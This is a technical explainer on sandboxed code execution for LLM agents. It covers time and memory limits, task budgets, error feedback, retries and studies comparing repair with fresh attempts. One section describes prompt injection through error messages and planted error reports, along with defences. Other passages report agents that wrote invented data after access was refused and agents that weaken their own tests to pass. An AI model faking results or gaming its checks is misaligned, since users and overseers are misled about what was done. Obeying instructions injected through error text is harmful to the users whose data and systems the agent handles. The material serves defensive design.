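Other agents need much less memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), each sandbox used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at its peak, so 512 fitted into 100 GB. The coding agents' large peaks came mostly from running test suites and installing software. A host whose scripts only calculate averages over a few thousand orders should not copy its memory limit from a coding benchmark.

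A container has two memory settings, the amount the system guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic's engineers varied the gap between them, along with the other resources, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). When both settings equalled the benchmark's recommendation, 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. With a kill threshold of three times the recommendation, the figure was 2.1%, and with no limit it was 0.5%.

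Up to the threefold threshold, the extra room made no clear difference to how many tasks the agent solved, because most of the killed runs would have failed anyway. Above it, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing a full set of data-science libraries for a calculation that a short script could do without them. Anthropic recommends keeping the threshold low enough that it doesn't raise scores, which makes sense for comparing models. An operator who only wants the right answer and has memory to spare has no reason to rule out the heavier approaches.

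### Current defaults

Many developers never run such tests and keep the limits that come with the product.

| Product | Time | Data and output | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents, local | 30 s | 50,000 characters of printed text | |
| smolagents, WebAssembly | 60 s | | |
| Google Code Execution | 300 s | 100 MB per request or response | |
| Monty | none unless set | 10 MiB of collected printed text | 1,000 host calls per session, no memory limit unless set |
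| monty-server | 60 s of execution per session, 300 s per request | | 64 MiB of memory, session ends after 3,600 s |

The smolagents values are for version 1.25.0 and come from Hugging Face's *Python code executors*, which also shows that a developer can turn off the 30-second limit. Google's time limit comes from Google Cloud's *Code Execution troubleshooting*, which suggests breaking up any task that exceeds it. That guide applies the 100 MB limit to files, but Google Cloud's *Code Execution* applies it to the entire request or response, so files sent together share it. The last row comes from Pydantic's *Running monty-server*, which describes a server that hosts Monty workers and still uses an earlier Monty version's option names.

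The time limits differ by a factor of ten between smolagents' local setting and Google's, and they don't all measure the same thing. The 60-second limit in monty-server covers all the runs in a session combined and excludes time spent waiting for the client. The 300-second limit in the same row covers a single request, including those waits.

### What a limit on each run leaves out

Time spent waiting for host calls is often the largest thing a budget leaves uncounted. Monty's clocks stop during these calls, so a slow database doesn't use up a script's budget. But suppose a script calls a host function 1,000 times, each call takes 0.2 seconds, and the script itself needs 50 microseconds between calls. The user waits 200 seconds, but the execution clock shows only 0.05 seconds, well within even a one-second budget. A deadline on each response doesn't help either, because it restarts after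 every call. If the function queries a paid service at one cent per call, the run also costs ten dollars.

Sleeping can take even longer. By default, Monty cuts any single sleep to ten seconds and counts it as one call to the host. A script could sleep 1,000 times, for nearly three hours in total, without breaking a default limit. Pydantic provides a separate cap on total sleeping time, but the host has to set it.

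Monty compiles a script before the execution clock starts, and restricts the script's structure instead, for example to 200 levels of nesting. If a script compiles more code while running, that time counts toward the budget. If the host measures CPU time itself, its measurement also includes compilation.

A script's memory budget does not cover the memory it uses in the host's process. Its printed output can take up 10 MiB there by default, and the in-memory files that the host offers it can take up another 50 MB. A hundred sessions that filled both would add about 6 GB to the host's memory use, and a memory limit on the workers would not prevent this.

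The budget also doesn't limit total execution time across retries, because the clock restarts with each run. Script C, the nested comparison, ran for about two seconds under a one-second budget, so three such attempts would take about six seconds. Three endless loops like script A would take about three.

Pydantic advises hosts that need a time budget for the whole session to add up the execution time each turn reports and end the session themselves. The host should keep this total outside the session, because the session may not survive a failed attempt. The limit of 1,000 host calls also resets with each new session, so three sessions could make 3,000 calls and keep the user waiting for ten minutes.

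None of these limits counts the model's work. Before each attempt, the model rereads the conversation, including earlier scripts and errors. If the conversation is 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long at the first attempt and each failure adds 1,000, the model reads 38,000 tokens over four attempts. Models also differ widely in how many tokens they use. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion.

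Whether the model or the sandbox costs more depends on the model's price. In the tests by Li and colleagues, processor time and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol but 74.2% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. The share of time spent running tools also varies widely. Coding agents in the *AgentCgroup* recordings spent 13% to 24% of their time running tools. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), a chemistry agent spent 85% to 88% of its time on one tool that computes the shapes of heavy molecules. A limit on tool running time would affect most of the chemistry agent's delay but only a small part of the coding agents' delay.

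### A budget for the whole task

To control the total, the host needs a second budget that covers every attempt at a task. For the sales manager's question, it might allow four attempts, 60,000 tokens, 20 cents and 90 seconds. The host needs all four limits because each misses something:

- The limit on attempts stops an agent that keeps repeating itself. In the *AgentCgroup* recordings, one agent ran the same test command 56 times in a row. But a single attempt can still take 200 seconds.
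- The token limit catches long conversations and long scripts, but not what happens while a script is running.
- The money limit should include the model, the sandbox and any paid host functions. With a cheap model, a host that counts only tokens could miss most of the cost.
- The limit on elapsed time covers everything the user waits for, including the time the model takes to write.

Before each run, the host applies the normal limit or the time left in the task's budget, whichever is smaller. If 3 of the 90 seconds remain, a script that would normally get five seconds gets three. The host also has to enforce the elapsed-time limit while a host function is running. If the model took 20 seconds to write the script with 1,000 slow calls, the host would stop the script after 350 calls, when the 90 seconds were up.

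Setting this budget risks the same two errors as setting T, and benchmarks offer some evidence on both. On the repaired Terminal-Bench, Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of failed attempts had run out of time. When they gave some agents longer, a gap of 20 percentage points between two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools, closed with GPT-5.4. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5. The original limit had therefore made slower agents look less capable than they were.

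On harder tasks, most of the agents that run out of time seem to be far from finishing. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), 79% of the unsuccessful runs reached the 90-minute limit while the agent was still working, but their average reward for partial progress was only 0.10 to 0.35, depending on the model. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. They scored 20.7 out of 100 on average, compared with 33.2 for the rest. They also scored lower within each level of difficulty, so harder tasks alone do not explain the gap. Only a test with a longer limit can show whether more time would have helped, so the GPT-5.4 result is stronger evidence than these low scores.

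Stopping a whole task also throws away more work than stopping one script. *Benchmarks as Software*, a shorter account of the Terminal-Bench audit by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, examined failed attempts on the tasks that needed repair and found that 28.8% of the tokens had gone into work that the repaired version confirmed as solvable. Tight limits were only one of the faults, however. A host can save some of this work by keeping what the agent has finished. *Agents' Last Exam* does so by scoring whatever files exist when time runs out. Similarly, the host could give the sales manager the averages for the regions the agent had completed, as long as it clearly marks the others as missing.

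## What does the agent learn when its code fails?

A task's budget allows only a few attempts, so the agent has to find the fault quickly. It can't watch the script run and learns about a failure only from the text that the host adds to the conversation.

### One failing script and its message

In this variant of the sales example, the agent uses the right columns, but one region had no orders last month:

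```python
def average(rows):
    total = sum(row["order_total"] for row in rows)
    return total / len(rows)

orders = get_orders()
print(len(orders), "orders")
result = {}
for region in ["North", "South", "West"]:
    rows = [r for r in orders if r["sales_region"] == region]
    result[region] = average(rows)
    print(region, "done")
```

The host should return something like this:

```
The script raised an exception.
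ZeroDivisionError: division by zero
  main.py, line 10: result[region] = average(rows)
  main.py, line 3, in average: return total / len(rows)
Printed before the error:
  30000 orders
  North done
  South done
```

The first line gives the kind of failure, and the second gives the exception type and its message. Line 3 shows which division failed. The script divides by `len(rows)`, so the list must have been empty. Line 10 shows that the call came from the loop, but the loop makes the same call for every region. Only the printed output shows that North and South worked and West did not. Without it, the agent might use its next attempt to find out which region was empty.

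The agent still has to decide what to do about West. If it makes `average` return 0 for an empty list, the result will have the declared type, but the sales manager will see an average order value of zero for a region that had no orders. It would be better to leave West out and explain why.

Monty gives the host the trace as a list of frames, one for each call that was in progress. According to Pydantic's *Errors*, a frame contains the file name, the position in the file, the function name and the text of the line. The host can display the whole trace, the exception type with its message, or the message alone. For the `KeyError: 'region'` in the earlier example, the message alone would be little more than the word "region".

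By default, Monty sends printed output to the host's own output rather than including it in the error, so the host has to request a collected copy to show it to the agent. When a line such as `assert total == 5` fails, standard Python raises an empty `AssertionError`, but Monty includes the two values it compared. An agent can therefore put an assertion before a risky step and get the actual values if the assertion fails.

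### Six kinds of failure

The agent needs to know the kind of failure because it determines whether a new script can help.

| Failure | What ran | Can another attempt help? | What the agent should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | nothing | yes | the line that Python could not parse |
| Type error found before the run | nothing | yes | the value or call that the checker marked |
| Exception | everything up to the error | usually | the failing line, or how the script prepares its data |
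| Budget kill | part of the script | only with a different method | the amount of work or memory |
| Refused result | the whole script | yes | only the form of the result |
| Failure of the host | nothing, part or all of it | not by rewriting the script | nothing |

Syntax and type errors caught before a script runs are the easiest to recover from, because no host function has been called and there is nothing to undo. Monty can type-check each script before running it, although this is off by default. Pydantic's *Type Checking* gives the example `"hello" + 1`, where the checker underlines the expression and labels each side with its type. If the developer also declares the host functions' types, the checker can reject a script that passes text to a function that needs a number. Monty adds these declarations to the script for the check, then corrects the line numbers so that the error points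 to the line the agent wrote. The checker can also detect much of what Monty's version of Python lacks, so it can reject a script that contains `import subprocess`, for example, instead of letting it fail halfway through.

The order of the checks affects how many attempts the agent needs. *PYTHALAB-MERA* (Iscan, 2026) describes a controller for coding agents that checks syntax, undefined names, the task's required interface, imports, execution and behaviour, in that order, and stops at the first failure. This avoids running scripts that cannot work, but the agent sees only one fault at a time. If it fixed only what each message named, a script with a fault at each of four stages would need at least five attempts, and the controller allows three. The controller also reports an error when it can't extract a program from the model's response, so the agent doesn't have to guess why nothing happened.

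Budget kills are harder to recognise because the exception type can be misleading. Monty raises a `TimeoutError` when a script runs out of time, but a host function can raise the same type when a database query is slow. Too many host calls end the run with a `RuntimeError`, which ordinary Python code can also raise. If the host has to kill the worker, as with the nested comparison in script C, it receives a `MontyCrashedError` with `timed_out` set to true. A host that described every crash as a sandbox fault would encourage the agent to resend script C unchanged. The host should instead tell the agent which budget the script exceeded and how large that budget was.

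A killed worker can't supply a trace, so the printed output may be the only sign of how far the script got. The message must also mention that the session was lost. Otherwise, if an earlier run loaded the orders into a variable, the agent will assume the variable still exists, and its next attempt will fail with a `NameError`.

When a result is refused, the message should identify the value and the expected and actual types, as in `result["North"]: expected a number, got the text "42.1 EUR"`. It should also include a note that the script ran without error. In the earlier example, the agent rewrote more than it needed to after such a refusal and switched to the wrong column. An instruction to change only the form of the result might have prevented this.

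When the host fails, the agent's script may be correct. For instance, Monty raises a `MontyConversionError` when the host tries to pass the sandbox a value of an unsupported type, which only the developer can fix. Other failures are temporary, but whether the host can safely retry depends on whether the script may have run. If a remote server refuses a session because the server is full, nothing has run, so the host can safely wait and repeat the request. If the connection drops during a session, the script may have run, so Pydantic warns against repeating the request automatically. A script that sends invoices could send them twice. Even after an orderly server shutdown, Monty may repeat a call to a host function when the host restores a session that was waiting for that function.

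### Retries that the model doesn't see

The host should handle its own temporary failures without involving the agent. If it told the agent that a server was full, the agent might rewrite a correct script and introduce a mistake.

Pydantic AI, a library for building agents, makes this distinction in its own retries, which Pydantic's *Retries* divides into five layers. The lowest layer resends the same request to the model's provider, for example after a dropped connection, and the next sends the request to a different model. Neither layer reports the failure to the model. The other three prompt the model to correct a tool call, a final answer or a response that the developer's own code rejected. Each correction requires another request to the model. When a tool call fails, the model receives an error message in place of the tool's result, ending with "Fix the errors and try again."

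Each layer limits its retries separately, so the total number of requests is hard to predict. If the lowest layer tries each request up to three times and the agent makes four attempts, the provider could receive twelve requests, although the conversation shows only four.

By default, Pydantic AI allows one retry per tool, so two attempts in total. The count resets whenever the tool succeeds. An agent that runs all its scripts through a single tool could therefore alternate between a short script that successfully prints the column names and an analysis that fails, without ever reaching the limit. The task-wide budget from the previous section would stop the agent.

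A developer also has to choose which errors should trigger a retry. If the code-running tool lets a script's `ZeroDivisionError` escape, Pydantic AI normally ends the agent run. To give the agent a second attempt, the tool has to turn the error into a retry request. If no new script can fix the failure, the tool can report a failed result instead, without telling the model to try again.

### Telling the agent to stop

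Agents don't always stop when they should. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested a coding agent on six tasks in which it had to fetch data and write a result file. In one condition, the data service refused access. With one model, the agent reported the problem in 67% of runs and wrote a file of invented data in 33%. With another, it did each in 50% of runs. When the software around the model added a note that retrying could not fix the error and that the agent should tell the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The sample is small, but the failure is serious for a host that checks only types, because an invented mapping from regions to numbers would pass the check.

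With Llama models, how the note was added to the conversation also mattered. In a larger test by Woo and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unfixable errors when it received the ordinary error message. It stopped after only 2% when they deleted the failed call and added the note to the user's earlier message, even though the note included the call's name and error text. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped every time. Most other models showed little difference between the two versions, but keeping the failed attempt is safer for a host that may change models.

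To add the right advice to an error, the software has to identify the kind of failure. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent whose software compares the error text with patterns for six categories, such as a missing file or a rate limit, and adds a prepared instruction for the matching category. Given only the raw error, the agent had often apologised without trying to recover. But text patterns miss many errors. When Woo and colleagues tested their rules on a benchmark whose errors they had not seen beforehand, the rules gave correct advice for 29.8% of explicit errors, wrong advice for 3.9% and none for the rest. A host that runs the script itself doesn't need text patterns to identify a killed worker or a refused result, because it took those actions itself. Guesswork is needed only for ambiguous exceptions such as a missing file, which could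 mean a misspelled name or a file that no longer exists.

### When to end the loop

*MuninAI* describes a repair loop limited to three attempts. The loop ends sooner if the same error recurs, which the system treats as a sign that the model is stuck. To compare errors, it computes a short identifier from the exception type and the innermost stack frame. It leaves out the error message, which often contains values that change between attempts. If the script fails on order 17 and then on order 18 for the same reason, the identifiers can still match.

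The comparison also depends on how the host identifies the frame. If it uses the line number, an agent could make an old error look new by adding a comment at the top of the script. The host could also mistake progress for a repeated error. If one line looks up two columns and both names are wrong, correcting the first name leads to another `KeyError` on the same line. Comparing the text of the failing line would avoid both mistakes, since the added comment leaves that text unchanged and the corrected name alters it. An agent that keeps rewording the line without fixing it would still get through, but only until it reached the limit of three.

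MuninAI also keeps tests written by the agent out of the loop. An agent that writes its own tests can pass them by weakening them, and the developers expect it would tend to do so. The tests must come from the task's specification or from a separate generation step. In the sales example, an agent that had averaged the wrong column might test only that every average is positive. A test from the specification could use three made-up orders with a known average, which would expose the mistake.

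The paper doesn't show that three is the best number. It reports that nearly all questions in which a tool call failed still ended with an answer, but this covers all of the system's tools and includes wrong answers. The terminal agent with the prepared instructions also gives up on an error after three failed recoveries, then carries on or asks the user for help. A host can set the number by checking its own logs for how often a third or fourth attempt succeeds. Some failures should end the loop at once. If a host function denies access because the user lacks permission, the agent needs to tell the user, because further scripts would get the same refusal.

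### What error messages reveal

Having an agent write scripts has the benefit that the data can stay in the sandbox while the model sees only the result, but an error message can expose that data. If a customer's name and address have ended up in the discount column, `float(row["discount"])` fails and Python includes the entire text in the exception message. The host then sends the name and address to the model and, if another company runs the model, to that company.

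Errors from host functions can reveal more because these functions run with the host's permissions. When a database rejects a login, the exception may contain the server's address, the account name or even the password. A full Python trace also includes file paths, which can show how the developer organised the host machine. If one service handles several customers, a badly written host function could include another customer's data in its error.

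Printed output is a common source of leaks. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent, and found security problems in 520 of them. Printing for debugging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerability patterns. Agent software copies whatever a program prints into the model's context, where a user can ask for it. The lines that helped the agent identify West reached it the same way as most of these leaked passwords and keys. A leak can also outlast the task. Pydantic AI keeps failed attempts in the conversation history, so if a developer reuses that history in a later run, the model receives the old errors.

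### Instructions hidden in an error

An attacker can also use error messages to pass instructions to the agent. If an order field contains a sentence addressed to the agent and the script tries to convert that field to a number, the exception message quotes the sentence. The agent then reads it while looking for advice on what to do next. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* describes a related attack through an error-tracking service, in which the coding agent cannot tell a planted error report from a real crash.

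Even well-meant advice in an error message can make a capable agent abandon a repair it would otherwise have made. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, tested five models on tool calls that failed because a login had expired, with no attacker involved. The models had a login tool and recovered in 82% of trials when the message stated only the cause. When an added sentence recommended a terminal command, which the agents could not run, recovery fell to 45%. For GPT-6 Astra, the largest of the newest models in the test, recovery fell from 75% to 6%, and in most of its failures it left the repair to the user.

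### Defences and what they cost

The host can remove secrets from an error message before the agent sees it. The simplest method is to search for the host's exact passwords and keys, which rarely removes anything the agent needs. Broader rules, such as hiding everything that looks like a name or a path, remove more of what it needs. For example, the agent can see from `KeyError: '[removed]'` that a column is missing, but not which one.

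Errors from host functions must be cleaned before they enter the sandbox. Otherwise the script can catch the original error and return its text as an ordinary result, and a filter on error messages would miss it. When a call fails, a Monty host can replace the original error with a different exception type and message, such as `PermissionError: no access to the orders database`, and log the original for the developer.

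A stricter host can build every message from fixed templates. *AgentVisor* (2026) describes a prompt-injection defence that uses them when it blocks a tool call. The agent receives a record with set fields for the type of failure, the rule it broke, the reason, the conditions for a new call and the goal it may still pursue. It then gets one chance to correct the call. If the explanation is specific enough, the agent can finish the legitimate part of its task, but an agent under an attacker's influence also learns which rule to work around.

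Templates for script errors could include the exception type and line number and leave out Python's own message. The agent would lose nothing in the case of the division by zero, but with a wrong column name it would lose the name. A compromise is to quote text from the message only if it already appears in the agent's script. The word `region` does, so the host can repeat it without revealing anything new. A customer's sentence from an order field normally does not, so the host would replace it with a description such as "text, 140 characters". This rule also hides harmless text that could help the agent. If the field contained `12%`, for example, seeing the percent sign would have made the repair obvious.

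Another option is to remove only the advice. Xu and Wu used a small model to delete every sentence about what the caller should do next, which brought recovery from expired logins back to 82%. Filtering 949 real error messages this way cost nine cents. But the advice is sometimes the useful part. After a rate-limit error, agents recovered in 5% of trials when they saw only the cause, and in 88% when the message also included an instruction to wait and the name of the call to repeat. A language-model filter could also follow an instruction hidden in the text, so it suits unhelpful messages better than hostile ones.

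Length limits reduce how much can leak and keep a long trace from filling the model's context. Python prints the exception type and message at the end of a trace, so a host that keeps only the first 1,000 characters may cut off what the agent needs. The host should shorten the middle of the trace and keep the last lines of the printed output. Monty cuts each value in a failed assertion to 120 bytes by default, but an attacker can fit a complete instruction into that space.

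Finally, the host can mark the error text as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This keeps all the information needed for the repair, but it works only if the model obeys that instruction. Iscan treats text recalled from earlier attempts as untrusted and lets only the validator decide whether to accept a program, but notes that this does not formally guarantee safety. Marking also conflicts with one effective way of getting an agent to stop, which is the user message that Woo and colleagues added. That message contained the original error text, so it would put an attacker's sentence where the user's instructions normally appear. A host could put only its own fixed advice in the user message and leave the error text in the tool result. Woo and colleagues did not include this arrangement in their main comparisons, so a developer would need to test whether agents still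 stop as reliably.

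## How much does error feedback improve the next attempt?

After a failed run, the host can return the error for the agent to repair the script, or discard the script and ask for a new one. A fresh attempt sometimes works too, because a model rarely writes the same script twice. The benefit of error feedback should therefore be measured as its improvement over fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

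Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.4, whatever happened before. At least one of two fresh attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If the second attempt is instead a repair that uses the error feedback and fixes a share r of the failures, the total is 0.4 + 0.6r, which is above 0.64 only if r is above 0.4. A loop that fixes 30% of its failures would raise success from 40% to 58%, which is less than the 64% from two fresh attempts without feedback.

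Real attempts are not independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.4, but three quarters of the failures are on the hard tasks. A fresh attempt at a failed task succeeds with probability 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.25, so repairs have to fix only 25% of failures to match fresh attempts.

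The drop can be much larger. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, gave four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model an initial attempt and five repairs per task. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the smallest model solved 63.5% within those six attempts. On the tasks where it had ended with a wrong answer, a single fresh attempt succeeded 10.9% of the time.

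### The first studies

Self-Debug (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had models such as Codex analyse the results of running their code and explain the code line by line. It allowed up to ten repair attempts, but successful repairs usually came within the first three, according to *The Debugging Decay Index* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2025).

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with writing the same total number from scratch. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on HumanEval and on 300 tasks from APPS, a harder collection. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs per APPS task and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each failure ten times, the rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Writing more varied first programs helped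 more than repairing the same one many times, probably because variety makes it more likely that one program is nearly right.

GPT-4's main weakness was diagnosing faults. When human programmers explained the faults in its place, the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Olausson and colleagues also found it hard to predict which tasks would benefit from repair, because the tasks a model repairs easily tend to be those it solves easily on a fresh attempt.

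Models can also practise repair during training. In *RLEF* (Gehring and colleagues, 2024), a model wrote a program for a competition problem, received the errors and test results, and tried again until it passed the problem's public tests or reached a limit, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The reward depended only on whether the final program passed held-out tests. Gehring and colleagues report that this training taught models to use feedback over several rounds, so results for 2023 models may not apply to later ones.

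### Repair against fresh attempts in newer tests

A model that receives an error message also sees its failed program again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated the two effects with a placebo. Small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, worked on 378 short Python tasks with up to eight retries each. After a failure, the model received one of the following:

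- the original task and nothing else
- the failed program and a notice that it was wrong (the placebo)
- the failed program with the failing input, the expected value and the actual value
- the same details and an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting the program.

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the tasks at the first try and 68.8% after seeing error details. It also reached 68.8% with the placebo, so the details added nothing. Fresh attempts, made without the failed program, reached 74.9%, so seeing that program did harm. Across the three sizes, models that saw their old program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Verma calls this *anchoring*. Padding the prompt with solutions to other tasks made no difference, so the extra length was probably not the cause.

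The harm was smaller for models whose first attempts were better, and at 7 billion parameters it was not statistically significant. None of the four conditions gave the model the error details without the failed program, so the details might still help on their own.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) tested larger models on HumanEval with five attempts per problem. The table combines some of the results.

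| Model | Repair with error feedback | Fresh attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 68.8% | 74.9% | Verma |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.0% | 82.0% | Verma |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | Arimbur |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | Arimbur |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | Arimbur |

Repair seems to work better with stronger models, but the differences are small. The gap for Llama 3.3 70B is four problems out of 164. Arimbur also let the model vary its wording at random in fresh attempts but not in repairs, which could explain some of the gap.

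Arimbur concludes that repair takes fewer tokens than fresh attempts, since Llama 3.3 70B used 112,000 for repair and 231,000 for fresh attempts. However, the model seems to have made five fresh attempts at every problem, even when the first was correct, for a total of 820 programs at about 280 tokens each. In the repair test, it failed 28 problems at the first try. If it failed about as many here, stopping at the first success would have taken at most 276 programs, or roughly 78,000 tokens, which is less than repair used.

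The advantage of fresh attempts is clearer on contest problems. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) compares independent attempts with agents working step by step on 216 problems from the contest site Codeforces. The independent attempts solved more problems, both for the same money and with the same number of model calls.

Running the code may add little when an agent repairs existing software. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) tested coding agents on fixing faults, in some cases without permission to execute anything. Unlimited execution brought almost no benefit, and Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without it. One reason was that 15% to 34% of the feedback from checking a fix was environment errors. An agent has more to learn from a run when it writes a script for data it has never seen than when it repairs software whose code it can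 read.

### When the message contains something new

Much of the benefit of a repair request comes from simply asking the model to fix the code, even without error feedback. Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, gave models 394 faulty Python programs and one chance to fix each. GPT-4o repaired 57.5% of them when given only a general request to fix the code, and 60.4% when given the output of the failed tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired 62.5% and 66.6%, respectively. Both models repaired fewer programs when given messages from pylint, a tool that checks code without running it, than when given only the general request.

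The newer version of *FeedbackEval* (Dai, 2025), which adds larger software tasks, reports success rates of 53.1% with minimal feedback, 57.9% with test output and 63.6% with several kinds of feedback combined. This ranking may not hold for other languages. Lalonde and colleagues repeated part of the earlier version with 50 Java programs containing logical faults, and found that test output was not significantly better than the bare request.

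Test output helps more on some kinds of task than on others, which the averages don't show. On HumanEval, where the problem statement contains nearly everything the model needs, test output gave GPT-4o no advantage (78.7% against 79.3%). On tasks taken from real software projects, it raised the repair rate from 35.7% to 42.1%, probably because it contained facts about the project that the model could not work out from the task description.

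*Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a code-writing tool with three models. When the opening prompt included the tests that the program had to pass, the first repair raised the share of solved tasks by 4.6% on average. When the model could learn about the tests only from error messages, the first repair raised that share almost tenfold. Build logs also contain information that a model cannot guess. In *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (2026), where models repaired software that would not build on a different type of processor, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose by 13.5% over three rounds.

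The sales agent was in this position when it looked up `region` instead of `sales_region`. Fresh attempts would probably repeat the wrong guess, since `region` is the obvious name. `KeyError: 'region'` shows that the guess was wrong, and the next script can print the real column names. Feedback should therefore help scripts that explore unfamiliar data more than the results on self-contained puzzles suggest.

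Adnan and Kuhn express the value of a message in bits. If a fault is equally likely to be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information. The verdict "a hidden test failed" conveys at most one. The program's output conveys at least as much as the verdict, and a *trace*, here a record of the variables' values during the run, conveys at least as much as the output:

I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; output) ≤ I(L; trace)

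A trace gives at least as much information about the faulty line, L, as the output does, and the output gives at least as much as the verdict, because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict. This information, I(L; ·), is the number of bits by which the feedback reduces the uncertainty about L. It is an upper limit on what a model could learn from the feedback, and the model may learn less. A trace also saves the model from simulating the program. If the model got each step right with probability 0.98, it would get through 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

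To test this, they retried the tasks on which five repairs had ended in a wrong answer. They added a trace, the values from the failing run, to the program as comments, and compared this with six fresh attempts. The four models together had 1,014 such failures on BigCodeBench. The models solved 299 of these with a trace and 227 with fresh attempts. (These counts work out to 29.5% and 22.4%, although the abstract gives 26.7% for traces.) The largest model gained the most, solving 58 tasks with a trace and 34 without. The share of retries that returned an identical program fell from 28% under ordinary repair to 8% with a trace.

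Models solved 22 of 449 contest problems when given traces and 29 when they made fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn suspect that the models had misunderstood these problems or chosen the wrong algorithm, in which case a trace would accurately record a program that does the wrong thing. They did not classify the faults to confirm this, and they ran each configuration only once.

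With traces from all the failing tests, 261 of the BigCodeBench tasks were solved, fewer than with a single trace, and each call was at least 1.5 times as long. Feedback that makes each call ρ times as long saves tokens only if it reduces the number of calls by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/ρ, which is a third at ρ = 1.5.

### Why later repairs achieve less

*The Debugging Decay Index* models the effect of the repair at attempt t as

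E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

E₀ is the initial effect and λ is the rate at which it falls, so the effect halves every ln 2 / λ attempts. On HumanEval, the half-life was 0.6 attempts for Llama 3.1 8B (λ = 1.11) and 1.5 attempts for Qwen2.5-Coder (λ = 0.46). Most of the 18 models lost 60% to 80% of the effect within two or three attempts. The curve fitted the data poorly for a few models, including GPT-4.

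Kiecker and colleagues found a similar decline with newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. They allowed ten repairs in six set-ups that covered writing code, writing tests and translating code. The first three or four repairs produced most of the gain, and there was almost no further gain after five to seven. How the gains changed from one repair to the next depended more on the tool than on the model. One tool gained little after its first repair, while two others were still improving at the third.

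This decline does not prove that models get worse at repairing, because the tasks that remain after each round are harder and fresh attempts also succeed less often. In Verma's experiment, the first two retries accounted for about half of the total gain, with or without feedback. The better test is whether a failing agent would do better to start again.

In 2025, Adnan and Kuhn tested clearing the conversation partway through repair, with nine models and six attempts per task. When they cleared it at the point where the effect of repair should have fallen by 80%, all nine models solved more tasks than with continuous repair. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 81.7%, and Qwen2.5-Coder from 94.2% to 94.5%. When they cleared it earlier, at a 50% fall, seven models improved and two got slightly worse.

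A host that allows four attempts could reasonably permit one or two repairs and then request a fresh script. Clearing the whole conversation would also delete useful facts, such as the column names. Keeping these facts and dropping the failed scripts should reduce anchoring, but none of these experiments tried that combination.

### Tests that the agent wrote itself

All these experiments used tests that someone else had supplied, but a host that answers new questions rarely has any. The agent could write its own tests, but they may be wrong, as Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. They asked four models to write ten tests per problem and then repair any program that failed them.

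Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 89.0% of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, on its first attempt. After two rounds of repair with its own tests, the rate fell to 79.3%. With correct tests, the rate rose to 94.5%. About 89% of the expected outputs the model wrote for HumanEval were right, but only 57% of its test sets were free of errors, and a single wrong output makes a correct program fail.

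Mistakes in the tests are a problem for a strong model because most of its programs are already correct. Of 100 programs, 89 would be correct. If 43% of the test sets contain a mistake, and mistakes are equally common for correct and faulty programs, about 38 correct programs would fail, along with at most 11 faulty ones. More than three quarters of the failures would then be false alarms, each prompting the model to change a program that works.

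A failed test is more likely to reflect a real error in the code when the problem is hard. GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% on contest problems when it was told only whether its code passed the tests it had written. It reached 48.0% when given the details of the failed tests, perhaps because a wrong expected value misled it more than a bare verdict did.

Traces avoid part of the problem because they contain no expected value. The model must judge from the intermediate values whether the program does what the task requires. When each model used traces from its own test inputs, GPT-4o's score on another set of basic tasks rose from 76.5% to 79.1%, while Llama 3 70B's fell from 71.2% to 69.6%.

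### A type checker as feedback

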